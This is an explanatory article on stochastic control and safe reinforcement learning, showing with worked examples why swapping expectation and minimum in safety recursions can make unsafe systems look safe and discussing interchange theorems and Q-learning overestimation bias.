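# Expectation and worst case in stochastic control: why their order matters and which safety guarantees remain

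## What are the expectation and the worst case taken over in a control problem?

Stochastic control studies how to steer a system that moves partly by chance, such as a drone in wind, a warehouse that restocks before next week's orders arrive, or a course of medical treatment. The controller acts repeatedly, and each action influences the system's response without fully determining it. To compare two ways of acting, we have to reduce the possible outcomes of each to a single number. An expectation averages the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, while a worst case keeps only the lowest outcome. Safety problems usually call for both, because chance drives the system and a single bad moment can wreck it. An average and a minimum do not in general commute, meaning that the order in which they are applied can change the result, so a calculation that swaps them can make an unsafe system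 appear safe.

### Scores that add up

The standard model in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and a probability distribution over the next state for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed so far. In the general definition that Grand-Clément (2026) gives in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a policy may use the entire history and choose actions at random. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, looks only at the current state and always takes the same action there. Grand-Clément likes this kind for a practical reason, which is that it would be awkward to explain to hospital practitioners why a treatment was chosen partly at random.

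A system that starts in a given state and follows a fixed policy produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The policy and the transition probabilities determine how likely each trajectory is, and the expectation in a control problem is an average over these trajectories.

The expectation is an average of trajectory scores. Usually each step gives a reward r, and a trajectory's score is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The value function v gives the expected score from each state onward. Computing it directly would mean averaging an infinite sum over infinitely many trajectories. A Bellman equation avoids this by expressing the value of a state through the values of the possible next states.

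The equation rests on a fact about averages called the tower property:

E[X] = E[ E[X | Y] ]

In words: sort the outcomes into groups according to Y, average X within each group, then average the group averages, weighting each group by its probability. A school's mean mark is the mean of its class means, provided that big classes count for more. Now write the score as r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …) and sort the trajectories by their second state, s₁. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can deal with the bracket separately, and the tower property allows its replacement by its average within each group. Under a stationary policy that average is simply v(s₁), since a system that has arrived at s₁ behaves exactly like one that starts there. Hence:

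v(s) = E[ r₀ + γ v(s₁) | s₀ = s ]

If the agent is free to choose, a maximum over actions goes in front:

v(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ v(next state) ]

This is the additive Bellman equation. Grand-Clément proves that for a finite MDP exactly one function v satisfies it, and that a single stationary deterministic policy achieves this value from every starting state. Policies that use the full history do no better than this one.

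One of Grand-Clément's examples has a hub, a good state and a bad state. The system moves from the hub to one of the other two states, then returns. Leaving the good state earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. Suppose that the better of the two actions at the hub leads to the good state with probability 3/4, and that the discount factor γ is 1/2. The Bellman equations are then v(good) = 1 + ½v(hub), v(bad) = ½v(hub) and v(hub) = ½[¾v(good) + ¼v(bad)]. Solving them gives the expected discounted reward from each state without averaging over infinitely many trajectories. It is 1/2 from the hub, 5/4 from the good state and 1/4 from the bad state.

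### Scores that keep the lowest moment

A sum is a poor measure of safety because good moments can offset bad ones. For example, a walker on a cliff path might be 5, 5 and −1 metres from the edge at three moments, where −1 means the walker has gone over. These distances add up to 9. A second walker who is 1 metre from the edge at all three moments doesn't fall, but has a sum of only 3.

The distance to the edge is an example of a safety margin, a number g(s) attached to each state that is negative exactly when the state is a failure. Larger margins are safer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention. Much of the literature uses positive numbers for failure instead, which turns every minimum into a maximum. The score that matters for safety is the worst margin, the smallest g on the trajectory.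 The cliff walkers' worst margins are −1 and 1, so this score ranks them correctly.

Fisac, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture on robots that learn, sets the discounted sum and the lowest margin over time side by side and gives each its own recursion. The one for safety applies to a deterministic system, in which state s and action a lead to a single next state f(s, a):

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

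Fisac explains it as "Keep the lowest value between now and later." The capital V here is a margin, whereas the lowercase v above is a sum of rewards.

The recursion returns the worst margin exactly, meaning the best worst margin that any sequence of actions can secure. To see this, let Vₖ(s) be that quantity when only the present and the next k moments count. For k = 0 there is only the present, so V₀(s) = g(s). Add a moment. For any given plan, the lowest margin is now the smaller of two numbers, the margin at this instant and the lowest margin from the next state on. No action can change the first number. Raising the second never makes the smaller of the two go down, so the agent loses nothing by making the second as large as possible, and the largest it can be is the maximum of Vₖ over the reachable next states. Therefore:

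Vₖ₊₁(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of Vₖ(f(s, a)) }

Extra moments can only lower Vₖ. With finitely many states, Vₖ can take only finitely many values, so it eventually stops falling and then satisfies the recursion for V.

One step of the argument assumes that nothing is random. "The lowest margin from the next state on" is a definite number only if the action determines the next state and everything after it. If the next state is random, the lowest margin varies from trajectory to trajectory.

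Unlike the margin g, the value V indicates whether failure can still be avoided. Fisac separates failure states, which are unacceptable in themselves, from unsafe states, from which failure is no longer avoidable. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has a positive g because it has not yet crashed, but a negative V because it can no longer avoid crashing.

The additive equation has one solution because discounting makes it a contraction, meaning that applying its right-hand side to any two candidate functions multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. Rao and colleagues note that the safety recursion lacks this property. It also has spurious solutions. For example, if every margin in a system lies above −100, the function equal to −100 everywhere satisfies the recursion but does not describe the system. The worst margin is the largest solution, and it can be computed by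 starting from g and working downwards as above.

Learning algorithms want a contraction, and Rao and colleagues credit Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, with the usual way of getting one, which mixes in the present margin at every step:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Unlike the undiscounted recursion, the discounted one is not exact. Suppose a system passes through margins 1 and 4 and then stays at −3 forever, with no control choices and no randomness. The undiscounted recursion correctly gives −3 at every state. With γ = 1/2, the discounted one gives 0.5 at the second state and 0.75 at the start, so a system two steps from certain failure gets a positive value. With γ = 0.9 the start gets −1.97, which at least has the right sign, and the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. Hsu, Rubies-Royo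 and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, built a discounted recursion for the related task of reaching a goal while avoiding failure, and proved that it errs only on the cautious side. They note that the earlier, safety-only version has no such guarantee. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) likewise objects that some recent discounted versions achieve contraction by changing what the value means.

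### Four things to take an extremum over

The safety recursion already contains a minimum over moments in time and a maximum over the agent's decisions. The minimum picks out the worst moment, just as an overdraft charge depends on the lowest balance of the month rather than the average. The maximum means that the agent chooses the best decision available.

A minimum can also be taken over disturbances, which are outside influences treated as an opponent's moves. Someone flying a small drone near a tree on a gusty day leaves room for the strongest gust towards the branches, however unlikely it is. The minimum can also be taken over probability models. If the chance of rain is 10% in one forecast and 50% in another, a cautious organiser plans the garden party for 50%. This worst case fixes only the probability of rain, so whether it rains is still random, whereas the worst case in the drone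 example fixes the gust itself. Robust MDPs, the main subject of Grand-Clément's notes, use a worst case over probability models, specifically over transition probabilities.

Several of these can sit in one formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can stay clear of failure, combines three:

V(s) = min over disturbances, max over actions, min over time of g

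The disturbance in this formula is a strategy that can respond to the agent's actions up to now but not to its later ones. At each step, the agent commits to an action, the disturbance responds, and the next margin follows. The formula contains no probabilities. Rao and colleagues also write a version for random dynamics, with an expectation inside the minimum over time. Putting the expectation there changes what the resulting number means.

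Most work that uses these recursions does not model randomness. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, classified fourteen of the main works by the kind of noise they handle. Five assume no noise, five assume an adversary, one handles plain stochastic dynamics, and three are mixed cases, including a method that uses a stochastic model for learning and a deterministic one for the safety calculation. Ganai and colleagues consider random dynamics more reasonable in many applications, because a controller that always prepares for the worst disturbance can be excessively cautious. They list random dynamics as unfinished work.

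### What a guarantee can assert

In a system with randomness, "safe" can mean at least three things. Under a guarantee on average, the expected value of some score or cost over all trajectories meets a threshold. Under a guarantee with a stated probability, the probability that a trajectory never enters a failure state is at least the stated value. Under an almost-sure guarantee, that probability is one.

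According to Rao and colleagues, much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cumulative cost, which is different from guaranteeing safety at all times. *From Gambits to Assurances* asks whether it is enough for a self-driving car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, which is a question about the second kind of guarantee, safety at all times.

### A small system for testing the claims

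A single four-state example is enough to distinguish the different calculations. It has no decisions, so the agent's choices can't obscure the result. The system starts in a state with margin 1 and always moves to a state with margin 4. From there it moves to one of two final states and stays there. With probability 1 − q the final state has margin 6, and with probability q it has margin −3, which is a failure.

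| State | Margin g | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Moves to the middle state |
| Middle | 4 | Moves to the good end with probability 1 − q, to the bad end with probability q |
| Good end | 6 | Stays for good |
| Bad end | −3 | Stays for good |

The following sections use two versions, q = 1/2 and q = 1/10. Failure is one-fifth as likely in the second version, but equally severe. Chance enters at a single step, so the expectation is a weighted average over two trajectories: 1, 4, 6, 6, … and 1, 4, −3, −3, …. The minimum over time is also easy to compute, because the margin stays constant from the third moment on.

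## Why does the order of expectation and minimum change the answer?

Suppose sunny and wet days are equally likely. An ice-cream stall takes €100 on a sunny day and nothing on a wet one, and an umbrella stall does the reverse. Each stall averages €50 a day, so the minimum of the two averages is €50. But every day one of the stalls takes nothing, so the average of the daily minimum is €0. The answers differ because averaging first offsets each stall's bad days with its good ones before the minimum is taken.

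### Jensen's inequality and the size of the gap

A safety recursion compares the margin at this moment, which the agent knows, with the lowest margin still to come, which depends on chance. Call the known number c and the random one X. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, takes this form for the minimum:

E[min(X, c)] ≤ min(E[X], c)

min(X, c) is never larger than X, so its average is at most E[X]. It is also never larger than c, so its average is at most c. Its average is therefore at most the smaller of E[X] and c.

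The middle state of the four-state example has margin 4, and with q = 1/2 the system moves to a state with margin 6 or −3 with equal probability. The right-hand side is the smaller of 4 and the average of those two margins, which is 1.5. The left-hand side is the average of the minimum in each run. That minimum is 4 in half of the runs and −3 in the other half, so the average is 0.5, which is 1 less than the right-hand side.

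An identity gives the exact difference in every case. The smaller of two numbers is their midpoint less half the distance between them:

min(x, c) = (x + c − |x − c|)/2

Put X in for x and average, and the result is E[min(X, c)] = (E[X] + c − E|X − c|)/2. Put E[X] in for x instead, and it is min(E[X], c) = (E[X] + c − |E[X] − c|)/2. Subtracting one from the other leaves

min(E[X], c) − E[min(X, c)] = (E|X − c| − |E[X] − c|)/2

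Let u be the average amount by which X exceeds c, counting zero when it doesn't, and let d be the average amount by which X falls short of c, counted the same way. Then E|X − c| is u + d and |E[X] − c| is |u − d|, so the right-hand side, which is half their difference, is the smaller of u and d. At the middle state, X exceeds 4 by 2 half of the time, so u = 1, and falls short by 7 the other half, so d = 3.5. The gap is 1, as before.

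The gap is zero exactly when u or d is zero, meaning that either X ≥ c with probability one or X ≤ c with probability one. The minimum is c in the first case and X in the second. X can therefore vary widely without creating a gap, as long as it stays on one side of c. The order matters only when it is random whether the worst moment is the present or a later one.

### Many candidates for the worst moment

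The same argument works for any collection of random numbers X₁, X₂, and so on:

E[inf Xᵢ] ≤ inf E[Xᵢ]

Here "inf", the infimum, is the greatest number that lies below or at all of them, and it equals the minimum whenever there is one. In a safety problem, Xᵢ would be the margin at moment i. The left-hand side picks the worst moment separately for each trajectory, after the fact. The right-hand side has to name a single moment in advance and use it for all trajectories. (A similar inequality holds between two opponents, where whoever chooses second, knowing the other's choice, does at least as well as by choosing first.)

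Suppose some moment k attains the infimum on the right, meaning it has the lowest average margin. The difference Xₖ − inf Xᵢ is never negative. If the two sides are equal, this difference averages to zero, so it must be zero almost surely. Moment k is then the worst moment on almost every trajectory. Conversely, if one moment is worst almost surely, both sides equal its average margin. For example, suppose a lorry's route has one low bridge. The height of the load varies from trip to trip, but the clearance is always smallest at the bridge, so a planner can look at the average clearance there and ignore the rest of the road.

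The condition that the infimum be attained is necessary. Suppose U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let Xₙ be 1 if U is below 1/n and 0 otherwise. Each Xₙ has expectation 1/n, so the infimum of the expectations is 0. The infimum of the Xₙ is also 0 almost surely, so its expectation is 0 too. The two quantities are equal, but each Xₙ is 1 with positive probability, so no index is worst almost surely.

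### One step as a pair of operators

A recursion applies the two operations again and again, so it helps to write them as operators, which turn one function into another. Let P average over the next state s₁, with the present state s held fixed. Let M take the minimum with g(s), the margin of the present state. For a function f that assigns a value to each state, the two orders are:

(MPf)(s) = min{ g(s), E[f(s₁)] }

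(PMf)(s) = E[ min{ g(s), f(s₁) } ]

MP takes the minimum of the present margin and the average next value. PM takes the minimum of the present margin and each possible next value, then averages the results. By Jensen's inequality, with c = g(s) and X = f(s₁), PMf is at most MPf at every state. They are equal at s exactly when f(s₁) − g(s) has the same sign for all next states that can occur. The inequality depends on both operators using the margin of the state the system is leaving. If PM used the next state's margin instead, the two would use margins from different times, and neither would bound the other.

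In a deterministic system only one next state can occur, so P and M commute, and the recursion that Fisac gives for such systems is exact. They commute for every f only if the system is deterministic. If two next states are possible, the two orders give different answers for any f that lies above g(s) at one and below it at the other. The same fact holds far beyond finite systems. *Weak Markov Operators* (2018) proves that an averaging operator must preserve all minima if it preserves the minimum of one fixed function and any other function. *Measure-preserving semiflows and one-parameter Koopman semigroups* (2015) adds that, on the usual kinds of probability space, an averaging operator that preserves minima simply evaluates f at one determined next state. For a particular system and a particular f, the two orders can still agree at many states, as they do wherever the present margin is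 lower than any that could follow.

The recursion V = MPV takes the minimum outside the expectation, and V = PMV takes it inside. Rao and colleagues use the first form, and *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it with a maximum instead of a minimum. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the second form.

Repetition lets the gaps build up because both operators are monotone, meaning that raising f at some state never lowers the result anywhere. Compare two rounds of MP with two rounds of PM:

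MPMPf − PMPMf = [MP(MPf) − PM(MPf)] + [PM(MPf) − PM(PMf)]

Both brackets are zero or positive. The first is the new gap that opens at the present state, which Jensen's inequality keeps from being negative. The second is the gap carried back from the next state, which cannot be negative because of monotonicity. A low present margin can keep an inherited gap from appearing at the present state, but no step can create a negative gap to cancel it.

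Moving the minimum inside the expectation at each step does not fix the problem either. Two rounds of PM give E[min{g(s), E[min{g(s₁), f(s₂)} | s₁]}], which averages over s₂ before taking the minimum with g(s). The true expected worst margin is the minimum of g(s), g(s₁) and f(s₂) on each trajectory, averaged only at the end.

### Three answers for one system

In the four-state example with q = 1/2, the three calculations all start from the final states, whose values are 6 and −3, but each gives a different number.

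With the minimum outside the expectation, the middle state gets min{4, 1.5} = 1.5, and the start gets min{1, 1.5} = 1. With the minimum inside at each step, the middle state gets the average of min{4, 6} and min{4, −3}, which is 0.5, and the start gets min{1, 0.5} = 0.5. The true expected worst margin is the average of the worst margins over whole trajectories. Half of the trajectories have a worst margin of 1 and the other half −3, so the average is −1.

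These numbers differ because each corresponds to seeing a different amount of the future before choosing a moment. Imagine an inspector who watches a run and may record the margin only once, and wants it to be as low as possible. The recursion with the minimum outside describes an inspector who cannot see ahead. At each moment she either records the present margin or waits, and she values waiting at the average of what comes later. She records 1 at the start because waiting would give her 1.5 on average. The recursion with the minimum inside describes an inspector who can see one step ahead. At the start she sees only that the middle state comes next, but she waits because from the middle she will see which end is coming. She then records 4 if the end is good and waits for −3 if it is bad, for an average of 0.5. An inspector who watches the whole run before choosing records either 1 or −3,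 for an average of −1.

This is a standard optimal stopping problem with the signs reversed. *Prophet Inequalities* (2023) describes a version in which a gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must permanently accept or reject each one, while competing with a prophet who knows all the prizes in advance. Rao and colleagues prove that their recursion, which combines task rewards with a safety value, also finds the lowest average over stopping rules that can't look ahead.

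The ordering of the three values holds for every system with a fixed policy and bounded margins. Count only the present and the next k moments. Write Tₖ for the true expected worst margin, Iₖ for the value with the minimum inside and Oₖ for the value with the minimum outside. For k = 0 all three equal g. Now suppose that Tₖ ≤ Iₖ ≤ Oₖ at every state, and let L be the lowest margin from s₁ on. Then:

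1. Tₖ₊₁(s) = E[min{g(s), L}] ≤ E[min{g(s), Tₖ(s₁)}]. To see this, sort the trajectories by s₁ and apply Jensen's inequality within each group, where L averages to Tₖ(s₁).
2. E[min{g(s), Tₖ(s₁)}] ≤ E[min{g(s), Iₖ(s₁)}] = Iₖ₊₁(s), since Tₖ ≤ Iₖ.
3. Iₖ₊₁(s) ≤ E[min{g(s), Oₖ(s₁)}] ≤ min{g(s), E[Oₖ(s₁)]} = Oₖ₊₁(s), since Iₖ ≤ Oₖ and then by Jensen's inequality again.

So if the ordering holds for k, it also holds for k + 1. Adding moments never raises any of the three values, so each converges to a limit as k grows, and the limits are in the same order.

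Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Beating the curse of dimensionality in options pricing and optimal stopping*, give an exact formula for the distance between the on-the-spot inspector's value and the true expected minimum. The formula uses the difference between the margin she records when she stops and the expected lowest margin of the whole run, given what she has seen so far. The distance is the smallest average that this difference can have under any stopping rule. In the example, stopping at the start gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and stopping at the middle gives 4 − (−1) = 5. Waiting for the end gives 6 − 1 = 5 in good runs and 0 in bad ones, or 2.5 on average. The smallest is 2, which matches the distance from −1 to 1. Chen and Goldberg then split the remaining stopping problem repeatedly in the same way, which expresses the inspector's value as an infinite sum. For the example it is −1 + 1 + 1/2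 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 1. They want the inspector's value because the price of an option depends on what a trader can earn without foresight, and they use the expected minimum because it is easy to simulate. That also helps a safety engineer who wants the expected minimum itself. Under a fixed policy, it can be estimated without recursion by running the system many times and averaging the lowest margin of each run.

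We can also bound the distance knowing only the range of the system's margins. Hill and Kertz (1981), in *Additive comparisons of stop rule and supremum expectations*, showed that the distance is at most a quarter of the range if the margins at different moments are independent. The four-state example qualifies because only one of its margins is random and the later ones repeat it. Its range is 9, so the limit is 2.25, close to the actual distance of 2. In most physical systems, however, the margin depends on the margin a moment earlier. For that case Hill and Kertz (1983), in *Stop rule inequalities for uniformly bounded sequences of random variables*, found the exact limit for each number of steps n, which grows with n. For margins between 0 and 1 and an on-the-spot value of 1/2, the limit is 0.25 after one step, 0.29 after two and 0.33 after ten, and it approaches 0.35. Over all on-the-spot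 values, it stays below 1/e, about 37% of the range. These limits help little with safety, because safety depends on the sign of a value near zero and the range may be large.

If the agent has decisions to make, the error can also lead it to choose the wrong policy. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, study agents that pursue the highest single reward of an episode, and note that expectation and maximum do not commute. In their example, two policies both earn 6 at the first step. One then earns 12 or 0 with equal chances, and the other earns 9 or 7. The expected highest rewards are 9 and 8, but a recursion that averages the second reward before taking the maximum gives 6 and 8, and so prefers the worse policy. Subtracting every reward from 10 turns this into an example about safety margins. Both policies start at 4, and then one moves to −2 or 10 while the other moves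 to 1 or 3. The expected worst margins are 1 and 2, but the recursion with the minimum outside the expectation gives 4 and 2, so it selects the policy that fails in half of all runs over one that never fails.

### A correct average can hide failures

With q = 1/10 the example has a worst margin of 1 in nine runs out of ten and −3 in the tenth. The expected worst margin is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Both recursions report 1 at the start, because the low margin there hides the gap that opened at the middle state. The general formulas show how the three values respond as failure becomes more likely:

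| Calculation | Value at the start | q = 1/10 | q = 1/2 | Positive as long as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum outside | min{1, 6 − 9q} | 1 | 1 | q < 2/3 |
| Minimum inside at each step | min{1, 4 − 7q} | 1 | 0.5 | q < 4/7 |
| True expected worst margin | 1 − 4q | 0.6 | −1 | q < 1/4 |

Reporting 1 instead of 0.6 is a calculation error that a better method would correct. Taking the correct average, 0.6, as proof of safety is a separate mistake of interpretation, because the system still fails in one run out of ten even though the average is positive. In a deterministic system, a non-negative value does mean that failure never happens, and it is easy to carry this reading over to random systems. Rao and colleagues, for instance, define the safe set of a policy as the states whose value is at least zero, in a model with random transitions.

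The two mistakes have different effects in the two versions of the example. With q = 1/2, the correct average is negative, which indicates a risk of failure that the recursions' values do not. With q = 1/10, the correct average does not indicate the risk, because its sign depends on how large the margins are in successful runs as well as on how often the others fail. The sign can change even if no run changes. If we measure all positive margins in the q = 1/2 version in units one-tenth the size, 1, 4 and 6 become 10, 40 and 60, while −3 is unchanged. The same half of the trajectories still fails, but the expected worst margin rises from −1 to 3.5.

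A negative value is more informative. If the expected worst margin is below zero, some runs must fail, because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. The two recursions never give less than the expected worst margin, so a negative value from either one also means that some runs must fail.

A correctly computed positive average can also support a statement about probability, provided that one knows how deep failures go. Suppose that every failing run reaches a margin of −d or lower, and let p be the probability of failure. No run has a worst margin above its starting margin g(s), so the expected worst margin T is at most (1 − p)g(s) − pd. Rearranging gives:

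p ≤ (g(s) − T)/(g(s) + d)

In the example, g(s) is 1 and d is 3. The bound is 0.4/4 = 1/10 when T = 0.6 and 2/4 = 1/2 when T = −1, and these are the exact failure probabilities. Substituting the value 1 from the recursion with the minimum outside the expectation gives a failure probability of zero in both versions.

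## Why can the ordinary Bellman equation mix a maximum with an expectation?

For a maximum, Jensen's inequality points the other way. The average of the largest of several random numbers is at least the largest of their averages, and usually more. Yet the additive Bellman equation contains both a maximum and an expectation, and Grand-Clément's theorem shows that it gives exactly the right value. Writing out two steps of it makes the puzzle visible:

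v(s) = max over a of E[ r + γ max over a₁ of E[ r₁ + γ v(s₂) ] ]

The agent picks a policy and then earns that policy's average score, so all the maximising comes before any averaging. But the equation puts the second maximum inside the first expectation, which seems as if it should make the value too high.

The Bellman equation gives the correct value because a policy is a rule that can make each action depend on what has happened so far. A commuter who leaves home with the rule "take the train if it runs, otherwise the bus" does as well as one who decides at the station.

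### Choosing a whole rule at once

Suppose an action leads to one of n next states, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Let wᵢ(aᵢ) be the expected score from state i onward if the agent takes action aᵢ there. Then:

max over (a₁, …, aₙ) of Σ pᵢ wᵢ(aᵢ) = Σ pᵢ max over aᵢ of wᵢ(aᵢ)

The left side is the highest average value that any rule can achieve, where a rule fixes an action for every state in advance. The right side is the average of the highest values in each state. The left side can't be larger, because no action's value exceeds the maximum in its state and no probability is negative. It can't be smaller, because the best actions in the separate states together form a rule that the agent may adopt. For example, suppose two next states are equally likely, with actions worth 10 and 4 in the first and 2 and 6 in the second. The four possible rules have average values of 6, 8, 3 and 5. The highest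 is 8, which is the average of 10 and 6.

The full proof repeats this step. Let vₖ(s) be the best expected score over k steps from state s, with v₀ = 0. After a first action a, no policy has an expected score above vₖ(s₁) over the k steps from the next state s₁, and a policy that follows a best k-step plan from each s₁ achieves this value. So vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of E[r + γvₖ(s₁)]. If every reward has absolute value at most R, the rewards after step k change the score by at most γᵏR/(1 − γ). This bound goes to zero as k grows, so vₖ converges, and its limit satisfies the Bellman equation.

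The proof relies on two properties of the problem. First, the score r + γ × (continuation) is affine and increasing in the continuation value. Because it is affine (a constant plus a multiple), only the average continuation from each next state matters. Because it is increasing, a better continuation in one state never lowers the total. A minimum with the present margin is increasing but not affine, so objectives that are not sums need a different recursion. Second, the policy must be free to choose separately at every next state. Together, these properties allow the best policy to attain all the inner maxima at once.

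### The general interchange theorem

A finite list of next states does not cover a continuous outcome such as tomorrow's wind speed. The standard result for that case is Theorem 14.60 in *Variational Analysis* (1998), by Rockafellar and Wets. Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021), in *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*, restate it and derive it from a more general theorem. It concerns a cost g(ω, u) that depends on a random outcome ω and a decision u, where u is a list of real numbers. A decision rule u(ω) assigns a decision to each outcome. The theorem gives

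inf over rules of E[ g(ω, u(ω)) ] = E[ inf over u of g(ω, u) ]

under three conditions:

1. The set of permitted rules is decomposable. If we take a permitted rule and replace its decisions on some event with any other bounded decisions, the patched rule must also belong to the set.
2. The cost is a "normal integrand", which is a regularity condition. For a given outcome, the cost of a decision can't be higher than the limit of the costs of decisions approaching it. The cost must also vary with the outcome regularly enough that the lowest cost has a well-defined average.
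3. At least one permitted rule has a cost whose positive part has a finite average.

Unless the common value is minus infinity, a rule is then optimal exactly when it chooses a best decision for almost every outcome. Reversing the signs gives the version for maxima. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) extends the result to certain infinite-dimensional decisions, such as choosing an entire curve.

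Decomposability generalizes the freedom to choose separately at every next state. Nature needs a similar freedom when it picks the worst probability model one step at a time. Chancelier and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition. For rewards, picking with hindsight from a finite list of permitted rules must never earn more on average than the best that the permitted rules can achieve.

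Shapiro (2017), in *Interchangeability principle and dynamic equations in risk averse stochastic programming*, gives a short proof for the case where every outcome has a best decision. At each outcome, no rule can have a lower cost than the best decision, and the rule that always takes the best decision achieves that cost. The proof uses only monotonicity, so it also works if a worst case over outcomes replaces the average.

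Raising the cost on an event with positive probability always raises the average, so a rule with the lowest average cost must be best at almost every outcome. The worst-case cost, however, can stay the same when the cost of a milder outcome rises. In Shapiro's example, the decision must be at least 0 in one outcome and at least 1 in the other, and the cost is the larger of the two decisions. Choosing 1/2 in the first outcome and 1 in the second is optimal, although 0 would have been enough in the first. A plan that is optimal for the worst case can therefore include suboptimal decisions in the other outcomes.

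### Choosing before and after the outcome

Suppose a player wins 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and nothing otherwise. Calling before the toss earns 1/2 on average, and calling after seeing the coin earns 1. A player who calls first can only use the constant rules "heads" and "tails". These do not form a decomposable set, since it lacks the rule that says heads on one outcome and tails on the other. The difference between the two averages is the value of information:

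E[ max over a of w(a, ω) ] − max over a of E[ w(a, ω) ]

Here w(a, ω) is what action a earns under outcome ω. The value of information is the most that a player who cares only about average earnings should pay to see the outcome first. It is never negative, because the player can ignore what they see. Partial information also has value. A tip that is right three times in four raises the player's average earnings from 1/2 to 3/4, so it is worth 1/4.

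The same timing determines where the two maxima go in the Bellman equation. The agent picks its present action before the next state occurs, so the maximum over present actions goes outside the expectation. It sees the next state before picking its next action, so the maximum over next actions goes inside. If the agent can't see the state, an equation that treats the state as visible can overstate what the agent can earn. When the coin is hidden under a cup, for example, such an equation gives a value of 1, but no policy can earn more than 1/2.

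Rahme and Adams (2019), in *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning*, show how a recursion can put the present choice on the wrong side of the expectation. They give each state a partition function Z, which adds up all trajectories from that state and gives more weight to those with high rewards. A parameter β sets how much more, and a second parameter μ penalises long trajectories. In a deterministic system, Z satisfies a simple recursion that corresponds to a realistic policy. For random systems, they first try averaging that recursion over the next state s′:

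Z(s) = Σ over a and s′ of P(s′ | s, a) exp(βr + μ) Z(s′)

The value function behind this recursion weights each pair of action and next state by P(s′ | s, a) exp(βr + μ) Z(s′)/Z(s). A real policy can change only the probabilities of actions, but these weights also change the probabilities of the next states. The implied policy therefore depends on the next state, which has not yet occurred when the agent chooses its action. Rahme and Adams warn that this policy encourages the agent to bet on highly unlikely but beneficial transitions.

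The four-state example shows the effect even though it has no decisions. Suppose the final states give rewards equal to their margins, 6 and −3, and all other rewards are zero. With q = 1/2 and β = 1, the recursion reduces the chance of the bad final state from 1/2 to about 1 in 8,100. The value at the middle state is then about 5.999, whereas the true average is 1.5.

Rahme and Adams fix this by treating a probability distribution over states as a single state. Each action turns one distribution into one definite next distribution, so the new system is deterministic. An exact solution would have the opposite fault, because a single action applies to the whole distribution and the agent can't respond to the state it reaches. But the new system has infinitely many states, so they approximate it with a recursion that has a separate value for each original state and takes a geometric mean over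 next states instead of an ordinary average. The recursion's policy depends only on the current state, and in the four-state example the recursion gives the correct 1.5.

### Why noisy estimates come out too high

The same inequality causes overestimates when an agent has to learn its values from experience. Let Q(s, a) be the expected score from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates Q. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′). This formula is correct for the true values, but when the estimates are noisy, the maximum tends to select actions whose errors are positive. The largest estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each individual estimate is right on average.

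The expectation here is over repeated runs of the learning process, not over next states (van Hasselt, 2010, *Double Q-learning*). The bias has the same formula as the value of information, with the errors as the outcome. But knowing the errors does not help the agent earn more, so the extra value is fictitious.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for m equally good actions with independent errors spread uniformly between −e and e. The m errors cut this interval into m + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the largest error lies on average m/(m + 1) of the way up. Since the interval has length 2e, the bias is

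−e + 2em/(m + 1) = e(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The bias is e/3 for two actions and 2e/3 for five, and the Q-learning update multiplies it by γ. It is largest when the actions are tied and disappears when the best action is so far ahead that no error can make another look better. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

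A small bias can make a long plan fail. If the only reward is 1 at a distant goal, discounting leaves neighbouring states with nearly equal values, and the bias can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz found that e must be below 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely when γ reached 0.98. One of their function approximators often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no reward exceeded 1.

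Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option to walk away. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates with γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 in one setting and more than $9 in another.

His remedy, the double estimator, uses two independent sets of estimates, one to select the action and the other to estimate its value. Errors that influenced the selection then don't affect the value, so the result is on average the true value of the selected action. The double estimator is therefore biased downward unless the first set always selects a best action. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and the first set picks the worse one in a quarter of runs, the estimate averages 9.5 instead of 10.

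Double Q-learning applies this idea to two tables of values, updating each with the other's estimate. In roulette, it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning. In a small maze, it found clearly better policies, although its value for the starting state was not much more accurate after 10,000 steps. This is possible because inaccurate values can still rank the actions correctly.

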